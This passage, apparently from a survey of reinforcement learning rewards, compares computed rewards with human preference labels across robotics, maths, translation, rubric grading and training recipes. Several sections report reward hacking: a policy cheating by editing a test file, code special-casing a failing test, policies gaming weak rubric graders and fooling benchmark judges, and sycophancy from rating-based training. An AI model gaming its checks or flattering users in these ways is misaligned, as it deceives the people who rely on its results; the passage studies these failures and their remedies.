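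On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train agents nearly as well as the true score did. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The seven Atari games were harder. Training on synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true score in Pong and BeamRider, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as those trained on 3,300 synthetic ones. In Q*bert, human labels didn't get the agent past the first level, perhaps because a clip of one or two seconds from that game is hard to judge.

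Human labels worked better than synthetic ones in two tasks. One was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the advantage was clear. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was cruder and helped less.

The other was Enduro, a racing game that awards points for passing cars. An agent that steers at random rarely passes one, so its score stays flat and it has nothing to learn from. Contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the score. It only matched the results of DQN, another algorithm that learns from the score, so the advantage depended on how well the score-trained agent explored.

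In both cases people supplied hints about how to reach the goal, which the true score lacked or expressed badly. Programmers call this reward shaping, and it can also happen without a person. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than with the true score, possibly because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high score.

The test that produced the Pong agent's endless rallies used labels from only the start of training. These labels were synthetic, so human mistakes can't explain the poor results. They were accurate for the agent's early behaviour, but were still a poor substitute for a score that also applies to its later behaviour.

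Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others average three to five runs, so small differences mean little. Christiano and colleagues had also adapted the robotics tasks to human judges. They removed the original rewards' penalty on large torques (twisting forces at the joints) because people can't see torque in a video. A computed reward can include such a quantity with no extra effort.

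Human labels have the clearest advantage when no score exists for the task. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers considered it unclear how to write a reward for backflips by hand.

### Human labels on the steps of a solution

In mathematics, people can judge each step of a solution (process supervision), while a script checks only the final answer (outcome supervision).

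Uesato and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found a faulty step. Every method sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one, by majority vote in the first two rows and with a reward model in the rest.

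| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, reward model picks the solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then the same | 12.7% | 3.4% |
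| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the simplest test of whether a computed reward can replace human labels. Training on answer checks produced almost as many correct answers as training on full human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But more of its correct answers came with bad reasoning. In one example, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It correctly found that the person uses six a day and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12, but it justified the multiplication by saying "there are 2 days in a day".

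The last column is noisy. Its 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The exact size of the fall from 12.4% to 5.5% is less interesting than the fact that the model behind the 5.5% had seen no human step labels and only five worked examples. Its reward model had learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. On individual steps, such a reward model agreed with human labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

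Answer checking therefore replaced step labels quite well here, but it did so through a learned reward model. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting the same result in other fields. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other fields bad conduct can help produce a good result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for human labels on MATH, which contains much harder competition problems. OpenAI's labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final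 answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of feedback. To save money, they used the large reward model instead of human labellers to provide the labels. Step feedback again gave better results at every amount of data. A third kind of feedback labelled whole solutions but marked a right answer with bad reasoning as wrong, and it did noticeably better than checking only the final answer. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore comes from avoiding false positives.

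Lightman and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of scale, since a little step feedback gave similar results to a lot of answer checking in their data too. They tested only how well a reward model selects solutions and did not train the model that wrote them.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero later made its large gains on AIME without step labels. This removed the main reason for thinking that difficult mathematics needed them, though it was not a controlled comparison. A checker can also produce step labels indirectly. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes methods that start from a partial solution, sample many ways of finishing it, and score its last step by the fraction that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. A wrong step can still get a high score, because a strong model may recover from the mistake.

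### What the final answer leaves out

A higher score on final answers doesn't show that the written reasoning has improved. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether a reader could check the answer from it. For the second test, another model is given the reasoning without the question and predicts the answer. If its prediction changes when the question is added, the reasoning was not self-contained. The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes alone does not guarantee either property.

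Right answers often come with valid reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the solutions to GSM8K questions that a trained model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For 23 of 25 questions, at least one solution with a right answer was sound. This is reassuring about the model's ability, but a student who sees only one solution needs that one to be sound.

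If a program only needs the number, a reward that checks the final answer is enough. If a teacher wants an explanation, or a developer plans to monitor the model by reading its reasoning, training also needs feedback on the steps.

### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

In translation, a signal computed from users' behaviour worked better than their explicit ratings. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied English product titles that eBay had translated into Spanish. Shoppers could rate a translation from one to five stars, and the study had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

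The shoppers' ratings were close to useless. Half of the titles averaged five stars. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase. The experts also agreed poorly with each other (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a five-point scale may not suit these titles.

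The other signal came from searches in which a shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site searched English listings, and the shopper clicked on a translated title. The team assumed that a good translation would use the shopper's words. For example, someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) clicked on a title that used "cerradura" for lock, so the title contained only one of the two query words. A program can compute how many of the query words appear in any new translation of a title, so this works as a reward during training.

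BLEU in the table measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU | Query words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 | – |
| Star ratings shuffled at random | 28.2 | – |
| Logged translations, ignoring the feedback | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| Logged translations, with a reward for matching the query | 34.5 | 68.1% |

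Training on real star ratings did no better than training on shuffled ones. A more elaborate method, which first fitted a reward model to the star ratings, raised the predicted rating but not the translation quality, because the reward model overrated translations with major faults.

The query reward mostly improved what it directly measured. Nearly all of the six-point rise in BLEU came from training on product titles, which were new to the starting model. The reward also had an obvious exploit, since a title made up only of query words would score perfectly. Kreutzer and colleagues prevented this by combining the reward with ordinary training on the logged translations.

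The study supports replacing casual star ratings with a task-based measure. It provides less evidence about labels from paid raters with clear instructions, which it didn't use as rewards.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

If the policy must sometimes succeed before it can learn, RLVR may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

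Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that, in several model families, models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR had taught the models no new reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's solutions could teach it.

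In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that a falling average can hide real gains. They found that some problems a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still have a 77% chance of failing every time. The paper therefore includes a separate analysis of sampling noise.

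Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained only on problems that the policy had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal when all eight attempts fail, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This method instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the average. Making the sampled wrong answers less likely makes other answers more likely, including correct ones the policy has never produced.

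A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks it gained at most 0.4 points over the original model, so the safer conclusion is that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Much of the narrowing came late in training. Continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points, on average across two benchmarks.

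Two studies from the autumn of 2026 support the view that RLVR mostly redirects existing abilities. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to recover 35%.

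The untrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had started on a good approach. But the few borrowed tokens changed all the text that followed, and solutions became nearly twice as long. Whether choosing those tokens counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. The mixed method also solved more problems than the trained model within 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), which again suggests that training reduces variety somewhat.

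Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training on maths. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every point, so the model's internal representation of these mistakes had not become any clearer. However, first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the period, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest version they examined had already been trained for 200 steps.

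*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite kind of evidence. It identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as behaviour that RLVR built from scratch. The two findings are compatible because they concern different features. New internal features also don't show that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

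The disagreement becomes smaller when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving the model at sub-tasks it can already do. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves the whole problem 60% of the time. The model already had the skill for every step, but a user would see it solve problems it almost never solved before.

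Training from a computed reward is slow when successes are rare. If the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, reaching a 50% success rate from there takes about ten times as many updates as starting from one success in 100. The equation assumes very large groups, so real training would be even slower. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning give no reward to learn from, and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems instead.

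When every attempt fails, people can help by demonstrating the task. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents learning from comparisons alone made no progress in the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even with labels computed from the true score, but benefited greatly from a human player's demonstrations. Unlike a checker that returns 0 for every failure, people can also rank failures, as the contractors did in Enduro, as long as some come visibly closer to success than others.

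### Transfer to other tasks

Even when training on checkable tasks works, its benefits may not extend to other tasks. Uesato and colleagues tested their models trained on GSM8K on somewhat harder pre-algebra problems from MATH. Error rates were between 60% and 70%, and the type of feedback made no noticeable difference.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well two reward models chose solutions to exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths. The model trained on human step labels chose better solutions than a simple majority vote in all four subjects. The model trained on final answers beat the vote only on competition maths, the kind of problem it was trained on, and did worse than the vote in the other three subjects. Each science subject had only 45 to 60 questions, and the models judged solutions rather than generating them, but the result suggests that learning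 which steps are sound transfers better than learning which solutions reach the right answer.

There is less evidence about tasks that no program can check. Training on maths raised the chat score only slightly in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and R1-Zero remained weak at writing. Bad behaviour can also transfer to other tasks, as Anthropic found with cheating on coding tasks.

This premise has the least support of the five, but a developer can test it cheaply. People compare outputs on the task that matters from before and after training, without knowing which is which. These labels measure the result and are not used to train the policy. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points. They would cost $160 at $0.40 each, or $6,000 at an expert's rate of $15 each.

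### Three decisions

Uesato and colleagues suggest a general rule of rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and judging the process otherwise. The following three cases are hypothetical.

Suppose a policy is trained to fix a bug in code that has a good test suite. One test fails because of the bug and 2,000 others pass. The reward is 1 if the failing test now passes and the others still do. This captures most of what a maintainer wants, but the policy could write code that checks for the failing test's input and returns the expected result. The developer should therefore hide some tests of the same bug from the policy, and run all tests where the policy can't edit them.

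Before training, the developer can sample 64 attempts at each bug and set aside the bugs with no successes. Testing time is manageable too. If the suite takes two minutes per attempt and each update needs 4,096 attempts, testing takes about 137 machine-hours for each update, or eight minutes on 1,000 machines. Transfer is a minor concern because the training tasks are the same kind of work as the final use. In this case, the computed reward can replace preference labels on correctness. Engineers should still compare a sample of patches that pass, because tests don't measure whether code is readable or easy to maintain.

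A program can check some details in a summary of a medical record, such as drug names, doses, dates and allergies, against the structured parts of the record. But a script that only matches drug names will accept "takes warfarin" even if the record shows that the patient stopped taking it in March.

Even perfect fact-checking doesn't measure whether a summary is good. A summary that copied the entire medication list would get a perfect score without being useful. What to include depends on the reader. An emergency doctor needs to know about a blood thinner, while a physiotherapist needs to know about a hip operation. Clinicians have to judge what each reader needs, and preference labels are a natural way to collect those judgments.

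A computed reward and human labels can be combined by setting the reward to zero for any summary with a factual error and ranking the rest with a reward model trained on clinicians' choices. Some summaries will still pass this strict rule, so the policy has successes to learn from. If a summary contains 40 checkable facts and the policy gets each one right 95% of the time, about 13% of summaries will have no errors. Clinicians in a hurry will miss mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, so each claim should cite the supporting line in the record. A program can confirm that the line exists, but a person may have to decide whether it supports the claim. The computed reward therefore replaces human labels for some facts, but not for the summary as a whole.

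When a model advises a distressed user, its designer wants the user to be safer and better off weeks later. No program can observe that outcome, and the signals it can observe are misleading. A user who stops writing may have recovered or given up, and one who returns every night may be getting help or becoming dependent. Users may also rate a reply highly only because it was agreeable, and training on such ratings is one likely reason the GPT-4o update became sycophantic.

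Training on long-term satisfaction could also reward an assistant for steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, a hypothetical case that Uesato and colleagues describe. Judging each reply on its merits doesn't reward such steering, because later changes in the user don't affect the score. Waiting for real outcomes would also mean trying untested replies on people in distress.

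A few narrow checks are still useful. For example, when a message describes immediate danger, a program can check that the reply gives the correct emergency number for the user's country. This check is valuable as a test before release, but using it as the main training reward would encourage the model to add the number to every reply, including one to a student upset about an exam.

The first and fourth premises fail here, so human judgment has to remain the main source of feedback. It should come from people trained in crisis support who can see the whole conversation. Even they will sometimes disagree about whether a person needs comfort or firm advice.

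## Tasks without a single right answer

Advice to someone in distress is an extreme case. For most essays, summaries and everyday requests, developers can train the policy on more than a record of which answer someone preferred, even if they can't check answers completely. People can explain their preferences, write criteria or supply good examples, and a program or model can use any of these to score new outputs.

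### Yes-or-no criteria from written comments

A preference label records which answer someone chose, but not why. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, recover the reasons from written comments. The NVIDIA team started with a public dataset in which up to three people had written a paragraph about each answer. A language model extracted principles from these comments, such as "clarity" or "includes inline comments". It marked each principle as met, not met or partly met, and quoted the words that supported the verdict.

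The team dropped the partly met principles because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. It also dropped any principle that the other commenters on the same answer had not raised in similar terms. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles. Three volunteers then checked 126 of them against the comments, and their majority verdict matched the extraction 88.9% of the time.

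A reward model learned from this data to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and one principle. Its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

A 90% probability of yes gives a score of 2.2. A score of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, whereas the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary.

During policy training, each prompt came with one principle, which was included in the reward model's input but not the policy's. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training against a Bradley-Terry model built from the same prompts and answers.

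Some of that eight-point lead may come from reasoning rather than principles. The yes-or-no model reasoned at length before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model returned a score immediately and was roughly 100 times faster. The team also built a quick yes-or-no model. Given a principle suited to each category of question, it scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 78.5% for the Bradley-Terry model. When the principle was always "accuracy of information", it scored 81.9%, a smaller lead.

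Keeping only the points that everyone raised removes careless comments, but also qualities that matter to only some people. Skywork's practice of discarding pairs that annotators could not decide has a similar effect.

### Rubrics graded by a model

Rubric training needs no comments on particular answers. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight w. A grader, usually another language model, then sets s to 1 for each criterion that the output meets and to 0 for the rest. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

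reward = Σ w·s / Σ w

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checklist grader was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. In another study they cite, rubrics worked better when their writer had seen a reference answer. Policies trained with those rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without one.

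In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) applied checklists to instructions with several requirements, such as "write three bullet points and mention Paris". Training only on a model's verdicts raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. Scripts score IFEval, so the gain can't come from responses that merely appeal to a grader.

A checklist can give a better training signal than one verdict on the whole answer. If the verdicts on ten items are independent, their average has a variance of at most 0.025, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. But with a checklist, an answer that meets nine of ten requirements earns about 0.9, even though it fails the instruction.

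Suppose the grader judges each item correctly 90% of the time. For a failed answer that meets three of the ten items, their theorem guarantees that the checklist gives the more accurate update if a single-verdict grader would accept at least 14% of such failures. The threshold rises to 70% for a failed answer that meets nine items. Partial credit therefore becomes riskier as the policy's answers improve and most failures are near misses.

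NVIDIA had a similar problem with tasks that use software tools. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that longer training kept raising the model's coverage of the tasks but not its official score, which depends on passing a threshold.

Using one model as both policy and grader is risky. When Dash and colleagues did so without safeguards, the model approved far too many of its own answers, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They reduced the problem by also training the model on correctly labelled verdicts and penalising it for approving answers indiscriminately.

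### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric reward can be wrong because the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. It can also be wrong because the rubric omits something important, so that a poor answer scores well even with a perfect grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

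Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that three leading models all rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

The weak grader's accuracy before training was little help in predicting this, since only about 10% of its verdicts on the untrained model's answers were wrongly favourable. The most common mistake, about a third of all cases, was to give an answer credit for a two-part criterion when it met only one part. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

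The strong grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

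About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways an answer could mislead.

A better grader is still worth having, because it reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. But the judges were models rather than doctors, and each setting had only one training run.

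*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes it to adding up the scores for individual criteria. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage of detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a reply gets the main decision right. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

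With ten equally weighted criteria, advice to go to hospital and a reminder to drink water are each worth 0.1. The paper tested what this scoring encourages by editing the model's answers before any training. Naming one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them. If the advice to go to hospital belongs to a group of four, omitting it lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 0.1. Grouping the existing criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Since most of the loss remained, missing criteria probably contribute to it too, as Mahmoud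 and colleagues argue.

Medicine may be an especially bad case, because one wrong decision can outweigh everything else in the answer. In the same paper, two judge models that saw no rubric almost always preferred the work of a policy trained on writing tasks to that of the untrained model.

### Rewards built from reference texts

A developer can avoid using a grader model during training by comparing outputs with a good reference answer. ROUGE does this badly because it gives credit for every shared word, however unimportant. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count only keywords, which make up about 15% of the reference answer.

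Before training, a language model lists the points an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each. A program then finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the output and the reference answer, ignoring any keywords in between. The score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose the reference mentions fluids, paracetamol, rash and doctor, in that order. An answer that mentions only fluids, rash and doctor scores 3/4. An answer that mentions all four but puts doctor first also scores 3/4, because only three are in the right order.

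The reward is the average of this content score and a style score. The style score comes from short programs, also written by a language model, that check properties such as length and formatting.

The team compared several rewards on 10,000 prompts. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU overlap with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
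| Policy's own probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Imitating 100,000 references, with no reward | 30.5 | 38.5 |

The keyword reward did best, and training with it took less than 1% more compute than training with random rewards. It beat imitation only slightly, but imitation needed ten times as many examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so the policy learned to cover what that model would cover, which may not be what users want. A bare list of keywords in the right order would also get the full content score, so only the style checks could penalize it.

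The method in the second row of the table rewards the policy for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Gupta and Joshi note that such rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Correct, and like a person's work

For some tasks, a check covers only part of what matters. Tests can confirm that a bug fix works, but not that a programmer would still recognise the code. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) covers the rest using examples of human work, without asking anyone to judge the policy's outputs.

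In their method, VARL, a second model called a discriminator learns to distinguish the example outputs from the policy's. It keeps training as the policy changes. The reward is

(1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is one of the examples. A correct fix with D = 0.5 earns 0.5, while a correct fix that looks nothing like human work, with D = 0.05, earns 0.05. An incorrect fix earns nothing, however natural it looks. If the method added the two parts instead, an incorrect fix with D = 0.5 would still earn 0.5. Adding them worked about as well in bug fixing, but multiplying worked better in a task where the policy could cheat.

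In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the tests alone, and kept its edits about as small as human ones. The policy trained only on tests rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

Stories have no test of correctness, so a language model instead judged whether the policy's story was better than one written by a human. VARL raised the policy's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judgments alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

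The third task was arithmetic with a deliberately flawed check, which let the policy cheat by editing the test file. The policy trained on this check cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. VARL reduced the cheating rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Under VARL, cheating began to spread around step 30 but then declined, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. The examples in this task came from another model, and 10% of them contained cheating. If most of them had, the discriminator would have had no basis for penalising it.

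A discriminator can also learn superficial differences. When one was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung back and forth during training. The team had to give it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. The method also inherently gives less reward to a fix written in a clearer style than any person's, because the style is different.

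### How published recipes mix the rewards

The simplest way to combine a checker with a preference reward model is to add their scores. In *Tulu 3*'s test of this, the checked reward worked better alone, apparently because the reward model's scores added noise. The reward model was still useful for initializing PPO's value model, which predicts rewards and gave the best results when it started as a copy of the reward model.

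DeepSeek instead separated the two rewards in time, holding back preference rewards until late in R1's training to limit reward hacking.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) apply the same reasoning to a whole training pipeline in *Rufus-Air*. They train a 106-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and seven stages of reinforcement learning. Reasoning and coding come first, with rewards from checkers, and RLHF comes last, so that the reward that is easiest to game is used for the shortest time.

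The order of the stages does not depend on whether a model computes the reward. The third reinforcement learning stage teaches instruction following with a rubric grader, yet it comes before two stages that use rules and tests. Chang and colleagues reason that the model could already follow instructions fairly well, which left little room for gaming the grader, and they saw no serious reward hacking. During that stage, the score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8.

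The RLHF stage raised the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6 to 53.0, still below the 60.3 of the official chat model built from the same starting point. Scores on two of three search benchmarks barely changed, and the third fell by 2.6 points. Chat training did much more damage to maths in Meta's experiment.

A language model also judges that benchmark, so some of the improvement may not be real. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on the benchmark with outputs that fooled the judge.

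Other recipes put preference training elsewhere or leave it out:

- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that has RLHF after two stages of checked rewards, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.
- Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has RLHF first and then trains on tasks that involve using tools and fixing software.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO before RLVR, and extends RLVR from maths to code and general chat.
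- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers two models. The larger one gets both kinds of reward, and the smaller one only RLVR.
- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) rules out RLHF because a program can check every prompt in the training data, so a reward model would only add noise.

These recipes use preference rewards mainly for open-ended chat, creative writing and the style of a model's replies. Verma says these rewards give a model "taste" and that developers often skip them for reasoning and agent work.

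A stage called RLHF does not always use new human labels, even for tasks without a single right answer. Chang and colleagues commissioned none, DeepSeek used a language model to make its helpfulness comparisons, and Bolt reuses the reward model from a larger NVIDIA model. People often contribute directly through older preference data, written comments like those used in RLBFF, or expert criteria like those physicians wrote for HealthBench.

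### Is a rubric a computed reward?

Developers disagree about whether model-graded rubrics extend computed rewards to new tasks or are another form of preference reward. The classification varies even within one company. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists chat and safety among the tasks in a stage of "verifiable" rewards, while Nemotron 3 Super uses RLHF instead for the quality of interaction.

Dash and colleagues compare a checklist to a suite of unit tests. The requirements are set before the policy writes anything, and the reward counts how many the output meets. The only difference is that a model decides whether each requirement is met. Wang and colleagues argue similarly for yes-or-no principles, which anyone can read and which mean the same thing for every prompt. A developer who doubts a reward can find the criterion responsible and check the model's decision, which is impossible with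 a single score from a Bradley-Terry model.

There are also reasons to group rubric scores with preference rewards. Jiang and colleagues place rubric graders among the reward models used in RLHF, which they criticise for rewarding superficial features. Whoever writes a rubric expresses preferences by choosing which qualities to include and how much each one counts. Gupta and Joshi class rubrics with rewards that have no trusted reference, since no answer key can show that a verdict is wrong. The failures also resemble those seen in RLHF, because the medical policies learned to write longer and fuller answers that were worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric scores "proxy objectives", though they don't call them preference rewards.

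Only some criteria are comparable to unit tests. "Gives the dose in milligrams" is close to a test because any careful reader can settle it, whereas a grader's verdict on "shows empathy" is a prediction of what people would think. A developer can tell the two kinds apart by having several people grade the same answers. If they agree on a criterion, their verdicts can serve as an answer key for measuring the grader's false positives and false negatives. Otherwise, the criterion is still a matter of preference, although it is narrower than asking which answer is better.

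The choice of criteria is a preference in either case, and measuring the grader's accuracy can't show whether any criteria are missing from the rubric. To find out, people have to compare whole answers without seeing the rubric.
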